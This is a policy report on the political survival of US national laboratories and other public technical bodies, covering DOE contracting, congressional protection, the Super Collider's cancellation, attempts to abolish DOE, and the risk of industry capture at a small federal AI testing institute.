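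From FY1998 to FY2009, Congress required DOE to open its laboratory contracts to competition unless the energy secretary granted a waiver and justified it in detail. An expert commission argued in 2003 that competition encourages efficiency in ways that oversight cannot, but DOE concluded in 2009 that most new operators had performed no better than the old ones. Each competition took about 18 months of DOE staff time and cost a bidder $3 million to $5 million. Fees could also rise. The University of California had earned less than $10 million a year for running Los Alamos, and the company that took over in 2006 could earn more than $70 million.

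Defenders of contractor operation blame DOE for much of its cost. In 2013 three Washington research groups, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that DOE had hundreds of field staff checking decisions that laboratory managers should make. They wanted the government to set goals, leave the methods to the laboratory and dismiss an operator that failed, without imposing new rules on the others. Their argument is persuasive about duplicated approvals but less so about safety, because Los Alamos had repeated safety failures under more than one operator.

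Some critics want ordinary companies to do more of the work. The Professional Services Council, the companies' trade association, argues that its members can do systems engineering as well as FFRDCs can, but concedes that the research laboratories have equipment that companies lack. It is hard to establish whether contractor operation costs more than federal operation, because only one DOE laboratory is federally run.

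### Britain's changes of direction

British governments have moved laboratories into and out of contractor operation. The National Physical Laboratory, founded in 1900, is Britain's counterpart to NIST. In 1995 a Conservative government handed its operation to Serco, an outsourcing company. The coalition government later decided not to renew the arrangement, and since 2015 the laboratory has been a government-owned company with two universities as partners.

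The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which designs and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, followed a similar course. A 1991 Act allowed contractors to run it, and they took over in 1993. A later contract with a group led by Lockheed Martin was due to last until 2025, but the Ministry of Defence ended it in 2021 and became the owner. The ministry wanted simpler control of the establishment while preparing to replace the warhead.

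In both cases the government took over the company that already employed the staff, so most people kept their jobs at the same sites. A long contract did not stop the government from taking over, and the laboratories outlasted their operators. Like DOE's laboratories, they did work that the government still wanted. Neither return to public ownership followed a change of governing party.

In 2001 Britain's Labour government split the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. About a quarter of the staff stayed in the ministry as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which kept the most sensitive work and the work that required impartial advice. The rest became a company, QinetiQ. An American investment firm bought about a third of it in 2003. QinetiQ joined the stock market in 2006, and the government sold its last ordinary shares in 2008. Ten senior managers had paid about half a million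 pounds for stakes that were worth more than £100 million when trading began. QinetiQ still runs test ranges for the ministry, but it answers to shareholders and can drop unprofitable research. The ministry could recover the Atomic Weapons Establishment by ending a contract, but to recover the research that went to QinetiQ it would have to buy a listed company.

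## Local jobs and congressional delegations

A laboratory's operator can defend it in court, and the people who depend on its wages can defend it through their representatives in Congress. Employment figures show how much a place would lose if its laboratory shrank, but not whether a legislator acted to protect it. Even when a legislator did act, the budget might have held up anyway. Roll-call votes are firmer evidence, but they don't show why members voted as they did.

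### From payroll to votes

Idaho's members of Congress have a strong reason to fight for Idaho National Laboratory, and members from elsewhere have little reason to oppose them. The laboratory's *Economic Impact Summary* reports that the laboratory spent $2.07 billion in FY2024, and that about $1.3 billion of it went to Idaho residents and businesses. Idaho has two of the 435 House districts. If taxpayers in all the districts had shared the $2.07 billion cost equally, each district would have paid less than $5 million.

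The laboratories' defenders still need allies, because the 17 laboratories have their main sites in 13 states, which elect 26 of the 100 senators. The host districts elect a much smaller share of the House. The energy and water bill makes alliances easier because it also pays for harbours, dams and flood defences. A member who wants a harbour dredged can support a colleague's laboratory and expect support in return.

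The table gives the budgets and staff numbers of four laboratories. The budgets are from the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) and exclude work for other agencies. The staff numbers are from the laboratories, except for Oak Ridge's, which is from a count by the East Tennessee Economic Council (2021).

| Laboratory | Staff | DOE budget, FY2026 | Request, FY2027 | Weight in the local economy |
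|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 16,487 (FY2025) | $5.13 billion | $6.75 billion | The county's next-largest employer has 721 staff |
| Sandia, New Mexico | About 16,000 (2025) | $3.21 billion | $3.98 billion | Its spending equals nearly half the state's recurring budget |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 5,151 (FY2020) | $2.21 billion | $1.86 billion | About a third of the 14,667 direct DOE jobs in Tennessee |
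| Idaho | Over 6,200 (FY2025) | $1.69 billion | $1.61 billion | About 1.9 per cent of the state's economy, counting suppliers and staff spending |

Los Alamos County depends most heavily on its laboratory. Gross receipts tax, New Mexico's version of a sales tax, supplies 73.6 per cent of the money for county services, and the laboratory is the largest contributor, according to the county's *Popular Annual Financial Report*. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026) reports that more than 65 per cent of employees live outside the county and that $515 million in salaries goes to Santa Fe County alone.

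Some of these comparisons overstate the laboratories' local economic importance. The Albuquerque Journal's *Sandia director says ‘our impact today is real’* compared Sandia's $5.2 billion of spending with the state budget, but much of that money leaves New Mexico. Of the $1.03 billion that Sandia paid to small businesses in 2025, $463 million went to firms in the state, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s economic impact sets record for 17th consecutive year*. Spending elsewhere weakens the case for Sandia's local importance but may win it a little support in other districts.

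About half of Idaho's 1.9 per cent is the laboratory's direct contribution. The rest includes what suppliers earn and what employees spend in shops. Studies of this kind also tend to assume that every job would disappear without the laboratory, although some workers would find other jobs. The full figure may matter more to a legislator than the direct contribution, because suppliers and shopkeepers are also voters.

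### What legislators have done

Pete Domenici was a Republican senator for New Mexico from 1973 to 2009, and for most of the years from 1995 to 2007 he chaired the Senate subcommittee that writes DOE's budget. In 1999 allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos led members of both parties to demand changes in how DOE ran its weapons laboratories. Domenici and two other Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Frank Murkowski, sponsored the plan that led Congress to create the NNSA that autumn. Los Alamos and Sandia kept their sites and their weapons work, and the reorganisation mainly affected the department that oversaw them.

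Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, chaired the same subcommittee from 2015 to 2021. In 2017, the subcommittee refused to close ARPA-E. But Congress had raised its overall spending limits by the time it passed the final law, so Alexander had more money to distribute than usual.

Mike Simpson, then Alexander's counterpart in the House, represents the district that includes Idaho National Laboratory. In 2017 he managed a bill that would have closed ARPA-E, but in 2018 he defended the agency on the House floor. These episodes show how much one chair's position can matter, and that it can change. Neither shows him protecting jobs in Idaho, since ARPA-E is not mainly a laboratory programme.

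Chuck Fleischmann, a Republican whose Tennessee district includes Oak Ridge, now holds Simpson's former post. Hill Heat (2025) lists him as chair of the May 2025 hearing on the administration's plans for DOE, which included cancelling more than $15 billion of infrastructure money. In FY2026, Oak Ridge's DOE funding rose by 4.5 per cent, while Idaho's fell by 4.8 per cent and Sandia's by 10 per cent. Fleischmann's position may have helped Oak Ridge, but the three laboratories do different work and their large projects start and finish in different years, which could also explain the differences. For FY2027, the administration proposed cutting Oak Ridge's funding by 16 per cent. Fleischmann's committee proposed an increase for the Office of Science, which sponsors the laboratory, but its bill is not yet law.

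The House also has a bipartisan caucus for the national laboratories. A caucus can arrange visits and collect signatures, but it has no power over budgets, and particular results are hard to attribute to it.

Legislators can also go directly to the executive, and it helps to belong to the president's party. The Idaho Capital Sun (2025) reported that in July 2025 Senator Jim Risch, an Idaho Republican, worked with the homeland security secretary on a new contract for cybersecurity work at the Idaho laboratory. The same month Schiff, Padilla and Lofgren (2025), three California Democrats, wrote to the energy secretary and the White House budget director asking them to reverse decisions that had already led to layoffs. In April 2026 the administration proposed cuts of about 20 per cent for Berkeley and 22 per cent for SLAC, both in California.

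The same request would give 21 per cent more to Livermore, California's third large laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. This complicates any explanation based on party, because all three laboratories have the same two senators. The difference must come from something else, most obviously the work they do.

### Do committee seats bring money home?

Such episodes suggest that a well-placed legislator can help a laboratory a great deal. Political scientists have tested this idea with data on federal spending. Evans (2011), in *Pork Barrel Politics*, describes how committees are central to their formal theories. In these theories, members seek seats on the committees that matter most to their districts, then use those seats to direct money there. Alvarez and Saving (1995), in *Congressional Committees and the Political Economy of Federal Outlays*, found strong evidence that members of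 important committees did this.

Senators who are good at winning money, or whose states need it most, seem more likely to seek a seat on the Appropriations Committee, so simply comparing members with other senators can mislead. In the Congresses of 2007 to 2010, committee members obtained more than twice as much in earmarks (money that Congress assigns to a named local project) as other senators. But *Cardinals or Clerics?* (Berry and Fowler 2015) found that senators who joined the committee partway through that period had been getting almost as much as its members before they joined.

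Berry and Fowler then used decades of federal spending data to follow legislators as they gained or lost committee positions. They compared each change in local spending with the change for members whose positions stayed the same. An ordinary committee seat brought no detectable increase in local spending, even on the Appropriations Committee and even for programmes that the member's own subcommittee funded. The chairs and senior minority members of the appropriations subcommittees got significantly more, but only from programmes under their own subcommittee. In a later article, Berry and Fowler (2016) noted that committee chairs direct most of the staff and decide when hearings and votes take place.

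The result fits the laboratories' history well, since Domenici, Alexander, Simpson and Fleischmann all chaired the subcommittee that funds DOE. The result also means that a delegation's protection can weaken quickly, because a chair may retire, move to another post or lose the majority, and the successor may come from a state with no laboratory.

The role of party is less clear. Some researchers think party leaders use earmarks to help their most vulnerable members, while others find that subcommittee leaders control most of the money. Berry and Fowler find that senior members of the minority party also gain, which suggests that the two parties share at least some of the money.

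These studies cover federal spending in general, not laboratories specifically. Unlike most earmarked projects, a laboratory existed before the legislator took office, which makes it even harder to separate the legislator's effect on funding from selection. New Mexico's voters may choose senators who promise to look after Los Alamos, and those senators then seek a seat on the relevant committee. A study of the Superconducting Super Collider, a laboratory that Congress cancelled during construction, is more directly relevant.

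### The Super Collider

The Super Collider was to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, sending proton beams around an underground ring 87 kilometres long. DOE invited states to compete to host it, and 25 entered (Westfall 1989, *The Site Contest for Fermilab*). Early in the contest, elected officials from 17 states urged a House committee to fund the project and preferably build it in their own state (Los Angeles Times, *17 States Are on Collision Course for Super Collider*). In November 1988, DOE chose a site near Waxahachie, Texas.

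*Reversal of Fortune* (Basuchoudhary, Pecorino and Shughart, 1999) argues that choosing Texas as the site removed much of the collider's political support. Representatives had good reason to vote for the project while their states might win it. Once Texas had won, the other states would help pay for the collider but get few of the jobs. The paper's analysis of House votes found that members from the losing contenders were significantly more likely than others to switch from supporting the project to opposing it.

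The table lists the main votes, based on Voteview's *Key Vote 101st Congress > House > Vote 108*, other entries in the same database, and reports by the Los Angeles Times and AIP. The exact question differed between votes. In 1989, for example, members voted on reducing funding, and in 1990 they voted on authorizing the project.

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
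| June 1989 | House | 330 | 93 | 78% |
| May 1990 | House | 309 | 109 | 74% |
| July 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | 63% |
| June 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | 44% |
| August 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | 66% |
| June 1993 | House | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| September 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | 58% |
| October 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | 34% |

The choice of Texas was not enough to kill the project, since more than three-quarters of the House still voted for the collider seven months later. Support collapsed only between 1990 and 1992. Meanwhile, the expected cost rose from a little over $4 billion to $8.3 billion, and by autumn 1993 the energy secretary was telling Congress it would be somewhat under $11 billion. AIP's *Looking Back* (1993) also lists the budget deficit, poor accounting and the lack of foreign money among the causes. Losing the contest for the site probably made members less willing to forgive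 these problems.

The list of supporters in AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) fits this reading. Texas members cast 27 of the 143 votes for the collider. Illinois, which had been one of the favourites to host it, supplied only two, although the state had 20 House members and two national laboratories, one of them devoted to particle physics. Both members from Idaho voted for it, as did the two from New Mexico who took part and the member for Oak Ridge. Some of them may have thought that laboratories should support one another, but the Illinois vote suggests that this support can't be assumed, and a new laboratory competes with existing ones for money.

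Party explains little of the vote, since 85 Democrats and 58 Republicans supported the collider. Newly elected members, many of whom had campaigned on cutting spending, were not solely responsible either. In the decisive vote, 81 of 113 freshmen (72 per cent) opposed the collider, but so did nearly two-thirds of the other members.

The project also had the kind of protector that Berry and Fowler's results suggest is valuable. J. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for DOE's budget and was the collider's leading supporter in Congress. After the House voted to end the project in June 1993, the Senate kept it, and negotiators from the two chambers agreed on the full $640 million. Opponents complained that the appropriators had kept them out of the negotiations. In October the opponents forced a separate House vote on the collider, and the House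 sent the bill back with instructions to end the project. The negotiators gave way two days later. Johnston's position had been most useful while the collider was one item in a large bill, and as chair he could do little once members had to vote on it separately.

Congress had spent about $2 billion. The Clinton administration had asked for the money, so this was not a new president closing a predecessor's project.

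Riordan (2016), a historian of the collider, thinks it was too large and expensive for one country to pursue mostly alone. He believes a smaller machine at Fermilab, the existing particle physics laboratory in Illinois, would probably have survived. But DOE could not give a project worth more than $5 billion to one state without a contest. Riordan and his co-authors estimate that building on a new site added about $2 billion to the cost. The contest therefore won the collider many temporary supporters but also made it more expensive, which gave its opponents one of their best arguments.

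The space station had similar problems but survived the same year. AIP attributes this to the station supporting more jobs in more places. Supporters who only hope for work can withdraw their support when someone else gets it, while those who already have contracts lose work if the project ends.

### What local support leaves undefended

The energy and water bill for FY2027 suggests that Congress protects spending tied to particular places better than it protects fields of research. The administration wanted to cut the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds local flood defences and harbours, by 36 per cent, and the House committee reduced the cut to 6 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the committee accepted the administration's request to fund no wind, solar or hydrogen research.

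A year earlier the administration had asked to close all but one of the government's regional development bodies, which pay for local projects in poorer areas. The Congressional Research Service reported that the House committee kept them but cut their funding by 19 per cent. Each is small, but together they serve many districts.

The National Laboratory of the Rockies shows the limit of this protection. DOE could change the laboratory's name and purpose without closing its site, so Colorado's members of Congress had no closure to prevent, though they could still argue over jobs. The FY2027 request would cut the laboratory's DOE funding from $510 million to $246 million. The delegation might get much of the lost funding restored by accepting work on gas or nuclear power. Local businesses would have little reason to object, because the new researchers would also spend their salaries locally.

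A budget can also hold up while people lose their jobs. Sandia set its 2025 spending record after a round of layoffs.

Scientific independence has even less local value. When the National Energy Technology Laboratory had to stop submitting papers for a time in 2025, no one in Pennsylvania or West Virginia lost wages because of the halt itself. Some legislators care about suppressed findings, but for reasons other than their district's economy. An advantage of this indifference is that local support puts little pressure on the results, since a restaurant owner in Los Alamos wants the laboratory to stay open whatever its experiments show.

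### Allies for a body without a large site

The US AI institute is too small to count on members of Congress defending it for its local jobs. At Sandia's average salary of $145,000, its whole $10 million budget would pay about 69 people, with nothing left for computers or travel. Spread over ten states, that would be about seven jobs in each. Moving the work to a national laboratory would give it a stronger congressional delegation, but $10 million is less than half a per cent of what DOE spends at Oak Ridge, so Tennessee's members would hardly notice if it were cut.

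AI companies are the most obvious substitute. ABC News reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. Companies may want a public tester because government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that a company may not, a good result reassures customers, and one federal test would be easier to manage than different tests in many states. Each company may also want its competitors to face an independent examiner.

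Support from AI companies carries a risk that support from a laboratory's neighbours does not, because the companies have a strong interest in the test results. The risk is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to examine, with or without bribery. The institute tests under voluntary agreements, so a company that dislikes a result could both refuse access to its next model and stop lobbying for the institute's budget. Staff who know this may choose easier tests, describe failures gently or leave results unpublished. Large companies might also favour expensive tests that smaller rivals cannot afford.

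Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the institute's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Its reports on named systems have disappeared, which is consistent with that fear, but nothing published so far shows that a company got a finding changed.

Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the institute more attention and money. But the president is also the supporter most certain to leave at a turnover, and a successor might see an institute closely associated with the White House as part of the old administration.

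Organisations that use test results have a different interest, because they need to know about an AI system's failures when deciding whether to rely on it. These users include defence agencies, hospitals and banks, are spread across many districts and both parties, and are worse off when reports stop. Some can pay for tests, but an institute funded by fees might neglect risks to people whom none of the paying organisations serve. Users are also harder to organise than companies, because AI testing is a minor concern for most of them and they may not notice that a report is missing until they need it.

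## Attempts to abolish the Department of Energy since 1981

Since 1981 a president, dozens of members of Congress and at least two presidential candidates have proposed abolishing DOE, but Congress has never agreed. The texts of the plans can be used to test whether the laboratories are too well defended for anyone to close, because they set out what would have happened to the laboratories if the plans had passed. They are weaker evidence of why the plans failed, since most never reached a floor vote in either chamber.

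### Reagan's plan to use the Commerce Department

Ronald Reagan campaigned in 1980 on abolishing the three-year-old Department of Energy, which he cited as an example of bureaucratic waste, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Do We Need a Department of Energy?* (1982). He announced a plan in December 1981 and sent Congress a bill in May 1982. His administration argued that higher oil prices had already led people to save energy and companies to produce more, so the government had less to do. It proposed moving most of the department's functions to the Commerce Department and smaller ones to Interior, Agriculture and Justice.

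The laboratories would have continued under the Department of Commerce. The Congressional Budget Office's *Analysis of the Proposed Reorganization of the Department of Energy* (1982) describes the nuclear weapons programme as moving there "intact". Under the bill, preserved in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Department of Energy (2 of 2)*, a deputy secretary of commerce would have overseen nuclear weapons, and an assistant secretary would have managed basic research, including particle physics. The plan disappointed some conservatives, and the Heritage Foundation complained in *Reagan's Fading Energy Agenda* that it would do little to cut programmes.

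Abolishing the department while keeping its programmes could not save much money. The Congressional Budget Office expected the reorganisation itself to save at least $3 million a year, with one-off costs of about the same amount. The administration announced savings of $1 billion over three years. GAO's *Analysis of Energy Reorganization Savings Estimates and Plans* (1982) traced this figure to a list of savings worth $424 million, of which $200 million was to come from buying computers jointly. Other items were programme cuts or management changes that did not require abolishing the department. In June the commerce secretary reduced the estimate to $250 million, which GAO also found poorly documented. According to a later GAO summary, the White House budget office objected that useful detailed planning had to wait for Congress to act.

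A Senate committee held hearings in June 1982, but neither chamber acted on the bill before the end of the year. The administration said in January 1983 that it would try again. In June it proposed abolishing Commerce as well and creating a trade department with no place for DOE's work. GAO's *Information on the Proposed Transfer of the Department of Energy's Functions* (1983) points out that DOE's functions could therefore no longer go to Commerce.

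DOE survived, but the prospect of its abolition helped to shrink its international affairs office from about 140 people to about 50. For FY1983, the administration requested only $400,000 for the office, all of it for severance pay.

### The abolition bill of 1995

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994. A month later, a group of newly elected House Republicans chose four departments to abolish, including DOE. The Cold War had ended and few voters still worried about petrol shortages, so the department's two original purposes seemed less urgent. Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader, endorsed the idea in March 1995. That June, Todd Tiahrt of Kansas introduced the Department of Energy Abolishment Act with nearly 50 co-sponsors, according to Government Executive's *Saving Energy* (1996).

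The bill would have turned DOE into a temporary Energy Programs Resolution Agency, with three years to dispose of its programmes. Weapons work and the cleanup of old weapons sites, which made up two-thirds of the department's activities, would have gone to the Defense Department (Oil & Gas Journal, *House Republicans Offer Plan to Dismantle DOE*, 1995). The bill left the future of civilian research open, and a commission would have studied what to do with the laboratories.

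Two research groups in Washington proposed more drastic plans. Jerry Taylor of the libertarian Cato Institute wanted to put nuclear weapons under an independent agency and privatise the laboratories. By his own rough estimate, his plan would save about $10 billion a year, mostly from selling assets and ending programmes. The Heritage Foundation's *How to Close Down the Department of Energy* proposed giving the basic research laboratories to the universities that ran them and phasing out federal funding for the research. Few universities could have afforded to run a large accelerator alone, so this would probably have closed some laboratories.

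The bill's supporters had trouble finding agencies that wanted the work. William Perry, the defense secretary, strongly opposed taking over the weapons programme. The National Science Foundation, a seemingly natural home for the civilian laboratories, mainly awards grants and had little experience of running large sites. The Environmental Protection Agency faced cuts of 20 to 30 per cent in its other programmes and could hardly take on the cleanup. Agencies also generally don't want another agency's staff, even when they are willing to take its work. Federal personnel officials cited in *Department of Energy* (Rezendes 1996) said this was because the newcomers would put the receiving agency's own employees at greater risk of layoffs.

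Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, defended the department in hearings and private meetings with members of Congress. She also made large concessions, with the administration promising to save $14 billion over five years and halve DOE's federal staff by 2000, partly by turning some units into separate bodies. The House Budget Committee listed DOE for elimination, but the Senate Budget Committee, which Domenici chaired, refused to do the same. Domenici still cut the department's budget request and warned O'Leary that poor performance would keep the department in danger. In November 1995 Clinton signed a spending law that kept DOE's funding close to that year's level, according to Sternberg's *National Labs Resist GOP Assault*.

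By mid-1994, before the abolition campaign, GAO had surveyed nearly 40 former officials and outside experts, including four former energy secretaries. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1995), none wanted DOE to stay the same, but only a minority favoured abolishing it as a cabinet department, and their ideas for its programmes varied. Most considered moving weapons work to the Defense Department and sharing the laboratories with other agencies, or perhaps privatising them. To keep the department, its defenders only had to stop its critics from agreeing on one alternative.

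### The Galvin report

Some of the laboratories' supporters also wanted to free them from DOE. In 1994 O'Leary asked Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, to lead a study of their future. His 23-member task force reported in February 1995, after ten months' work (AIP's *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995)). It concluded that the laboratory system was too large for its duties. But it most harshly criticized the detailed supervision by DOE and Congress, which it thought was already endangering the quality of the laboratories' work.

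The Galvin task force recommended that non-profit corporations run most or all of the laboratories under a board of trustees. DOE would have become a customer that paid for results without dictating methods (Yarris, 1995, *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*). Unlike the existing contractors, the trustees would have directed money to laboratories across the system. Galvin told APS News (*Inside the Beltway*, 1995) that he preferred to call the idea "bold" rather than radical, and that it had legal precedents.

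Rezendes identified several problems with the proposal. Someone would still have to check how a private body spent public money, and the government would need guaranteed access to the laboratories for weapons work. A new owner or manager would also have to honour the legal agreements DOE had signed with states about pollution at the sites.

Domenici told a Senate hearing that the existing system was broken, but he was willing to accept smaller management changes if the corporation proved too extreme. Ambrose reported that Johnston, the senior Democrat on the appropriations subcommittee, opposed the corporation. O'Leary also rejected it and instead set up an advisory Laboratory Operations Board of eight DOE officials and eight business executives. Galvin thought the board made matters worse by adding another layer of supervision.

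Its co-chairman, John McTague of Ford, was more positive, and in 1998 he gave the department a B for carrying out administrative reforms, up from a C- two years earlier. GAO was less impressed, because DOE had no measures that could show whether its reforms had worked. AIP's *A Work in Progress* (1998) counted about thirty reports on laboratory reform in twenty years, few if any of which had questioned the quality of the research.

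### A closure commission

Other reformers wanted to copy the method Congress had used to close military bases. An independent commission drew up a list of bases, and the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to overturn the whole list. Congress let the 1991 and 1993 rounds proceed because each affected only a minority of members, according to Washington Technology's *Base-Closing Panel for Energy Department?* (1995).

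Under this method, a laboratory closes if Congress and the president disagree, whereas under ordinary legislation it stays open. With the invented figures used earlier, the probability that the House, the Senate and the president all agree on a law to close a laboratory is 0.064. If closure instead goes ahead unless all three agree to stop it, and each wants to stop it with probability 0.6, then all three do with probability 0.216 and the laboratory closes with probability 0.784. The real figures would differ, but the rule can determine whether a laboratory closes even when preferences stay the same.

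Several bills in 1995 would have applied the idea to DOE. A joint hearing that September considered four proposals, including the laboratory provisions of the abolition bill (House Committee on Science, *Restructuring the federal scientific establishment*, 1995). *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mentions other proposals that would have ordered the laboratories to cut their staff by a third or more.

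The idea returned in the next two Congresses. *S. 236*, another bill to abolish the department, would have created a commission and transferred some laboratories to the National Science Foundation. The commission proposed in *H.R. 1577* could have recommended reorganising, privatising or closing laboratories. According to ProPublica's *National Energy Laboratories Reorganization Commission Act of 1997* (1997), members of both parties backed a separate bill that year for a commission to reorganise the laboratories while preserving their contribution to national defence, but it did not advance after April.

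Congress would first have had to create the commission by an ordinary law, which gave the laboratories' defenders a chance to stop it. Until the commission published its list, every host state would have had reason to fear losing a laboratory. That would have created many opponents, just as the competition to host the Super Collider had created supporters. The military also had hundreds of bases, some of which did much the same work, so it could close one and move its units to another. A commission choosing among a few dozen specialised laboratories would have had fewer such options.

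### The new nuclear agency of 1999

Only one of these plans became law, the creation of the NNSA, and it left the department in place. After the allegations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos, the Senate voted for a separate nuclear agency within DOE whose head would report directly to the energy secretary. House and Senate negotiators put a similar agency, the NNSA, into the annual defence bill. The House voted 281 to 139 against sending the bill back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy* (1999).

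Clinton signed the bill in October 1999 but objected to the new agency. He announced that the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, would perform the duties of its head until further notice, and that DOE officials could also hold posts in the agency. Richardson called the reorganisation "unworkable". Members of Congress complained that the administration was undoing the law they had just passed, and a House committee set up a panel to monitor how the administration carried it out.

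This plan had advantages over earlier ones. It did not require another department to accept the weapons laboratories or depend on a promise of savings, and its sponsors could point to a specific failure, the alleged loss of nuclear secrets. In the same year, U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy Elimination and National Security Protection Act of 1999* (1999) would have abolished the department and set up a laboratory commission, but it did not pass. The Congressional Research Service reported concern that the new agency might neglect the weapons laboratories' civilian research.

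### From campaign pledges to Project 2025

Presidential candidates later promised to abolish DOE. Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, said in a debate in November 2011 that he would close three departments, but he could not remember the third, which was Energy. Ted Cruz, a Texas senator, promised to abolish several departments, including DOE, in his campaign for the 2016 election. Neither candidate won the Republican nomination, and their pledges did not lead to a detailed plan for the laboratories.

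President Trump then chose Perry as energy secretary. At his confirmation hearing in January 2017, Perry said that after learning about the department's work he regretted proposing to eliminate it. He may have meant it, but he also needed the votes of senators, some from states with laboratories. His reversal is better evidence that he made the pledge knowing little about the department than that the laboratories had power over him.

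Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's 2023 plan for the next conservative president, included a chapter on DOE by Bernard McNamee, a former federal energy regulator. McNamee proposed keeping the department but renaming it the Department of Energy Security and Advanced Science and ending many of its programmes for developing and deploying energy technologies. He thought the national laboratories focused too much on climate change and renewable energy, and wanted them to concentrate on basic and advanced science. The chapter gave the government a larger role in science than the foundation's earlier plan, which would have handed the basic research laboratories to universities.

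The second Trump administration has redirected the department instead of asking Congress to close it. It has asked for less renewable energy research and more weapons work, and in November 2025 it removed the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy from DOE's organisation chart. These policies resemble McNamee's, but they had other supporters too, so the resemblance does not prove that officials followed his chapter. McNamee wanted to end ARPA-E, whereas the administration has asked only to shrink it, and the department has also kept its name.

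A president who dislikes much of DOE's work has good reason to prefer this course, because much of it can be done without a new law and it keeps the useful parts of the department, such as the weapons programme and the supercomputers.

### What the laboratories faced

The table shows what would have happened to the laboratories under each plan.

| Plan | Weapons work | Other laboratories | How far it went |
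|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's bill, 1982 | Transferred to Commerce | Transferred to Commerce | Senate hearings |
| Department of Energy Abolishment Act, 1995 | Transferred to Defense | Left for a commission to decide | House hearing |
| Cato Institute, 1995 | Transferred to a new agency | Privatised | Testimony to a Senate committee |
| Heritage Foundation, 1990s | Transferred to Defense | Basic research laboratories transferred to universities | Published proposal |
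| Galvin task force, 1995 | Kept, probably under a non-profit corporation | Kept, under a non-profit corporation | Rejected by DOE |
| Commission bills, 1995–1999 | Kept or transferred | Merged, privatised or closed, depending on the commission | Hearing on the 1995 bills |
| NNSA, 1999 | Moved to a separate agency within DOE | Untouched | Became law |
| Perry and Cruz, 2011–2016 | No detailed plan | No detailed plan | Campaign pledges |
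| Project 2025, 2023 | Kept | Kept, with a narrower mission | Some similar policies since 2025 |

None of the plans that assigned weapons work to another agency would have ended it. If Reagan's bill had passed, Los Alamos would probably have gone on designing weapons under the Commerce Department, much as it had survived the changes of parent agency in 1975 and 1977. Its survival since 1981 is therefore weak evidence that it could defeat a determined attempt to close it, because nobody with much power has made one. The civilian laboratories were in more danger, at least in the 1990s, when several proposals could have closed some of them or ended their federal funding.

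However, politicians may have left the weapons laboratories out of their closure plans because they knew that a plan that included them would fail. That would be real influence, but it would not show in the bills. Their texts therefore cannot be used to distinguish it from the simpler explanation that nearly everyone in Washington wanted to keep nuclear weapons.

### Why the plans failed

The small savings explain part of the failure. Reagan's plan would have saved almost nothing because it kept most programmes. Taylor's would have saved billions, but by ending programmes that people wanted to keep. Supporters of abolition therefore had to choose between saving little and provoking strong opposition. But Congress created the NNSA without expecting to save money, so savings mattered mainly when sponsors had promised them.

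The lack of a department willing to take over DOE's work fits the record better. Reagan's plan relied on Commerce to take over DOE functions, but he then decided to abolish Commerce too. The 1995 bill would have given weapons work to a department whose secretary did not want it. The reluctance had practical causes. In 1983, GAO examined 696 DOE and Commerce field sites and offices and found that 77 per cent had conflicting needs for location or buildings. DOE had expensive equipment in isolated inland places, while Commerce needed sites near ports and cities. Abolition was harder without a willing recipient but still possible, because Congress could have overruled a reluctant department or created a new agency, as it had in 1974.

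Divided government cannot be the main reason the department has survived. Democrats held the House in 1982 and the presidency in 1995, which made a law abolishing it unlikely, but the Republican Senate passed neither bill. Republicans later held the presidency and both chambers from 2003 to 2006, in 2017 and 2018, and in 2025 and 2026. They did not abolish the department in any of those periods, and in 2005 they passed the law that lists all 17 laboratories by name.

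Local opposition is the hardest explanation to test. AIP's 1998 account says that plans to consolidate, close or turn the laboratories into corporations failed partly because they threatened the territory of powerful members of Congress. It also says the plans were too ambitious and conflicted with how committees were used to supervising the department. Committee members could lose authority under a transfer even if no laboratory lost a job. Reagan's bill threatened few laboratory jobs and still failed, which suggests that concern about local jobs was not essential to the department's survival. That concern probably mattered more against a closure commission, but Congress never voted on one, so there are no votes by host-state and other members to compare, as there are for the Super Collider.

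## Technical bodies that were closed or left without staff or money

The Congress that failed to abolish DOE in 1995 closed two smaller technical bodies, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and the Bureau of Mines. Thirty years later the second Trump administration closed several more or stripped them of staff or money, mostly without asking Congress. Records of these cases show who acted, under what authority, and what happened to the work. They don't show how often technical bodies fail, because uncontested closures tend to leave few records.

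### Two closures by Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972 because members felt they could not match the executive branch's experts. In the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher complained that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The office answered to a board drawn from both parties and both chambers, and produced about 750 assessments, papers and other publications. Its last full budget was about $22 million. AIP's *Technology Assessment* (2007) puts its staff at about 200, while Government Executive's *Still Alive* (2016) gives 100.

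Republicans won the House in 1994 after 40 years in the minority, and they wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* calls the vote to end the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) a political gesture. Critics also said that OTA's reports arrived too late to influence legislation, that some were biased, and that other organisations could do the work. Congress gave OTA money for FY1996 only to cover the cost of closing, and left its statute in force.

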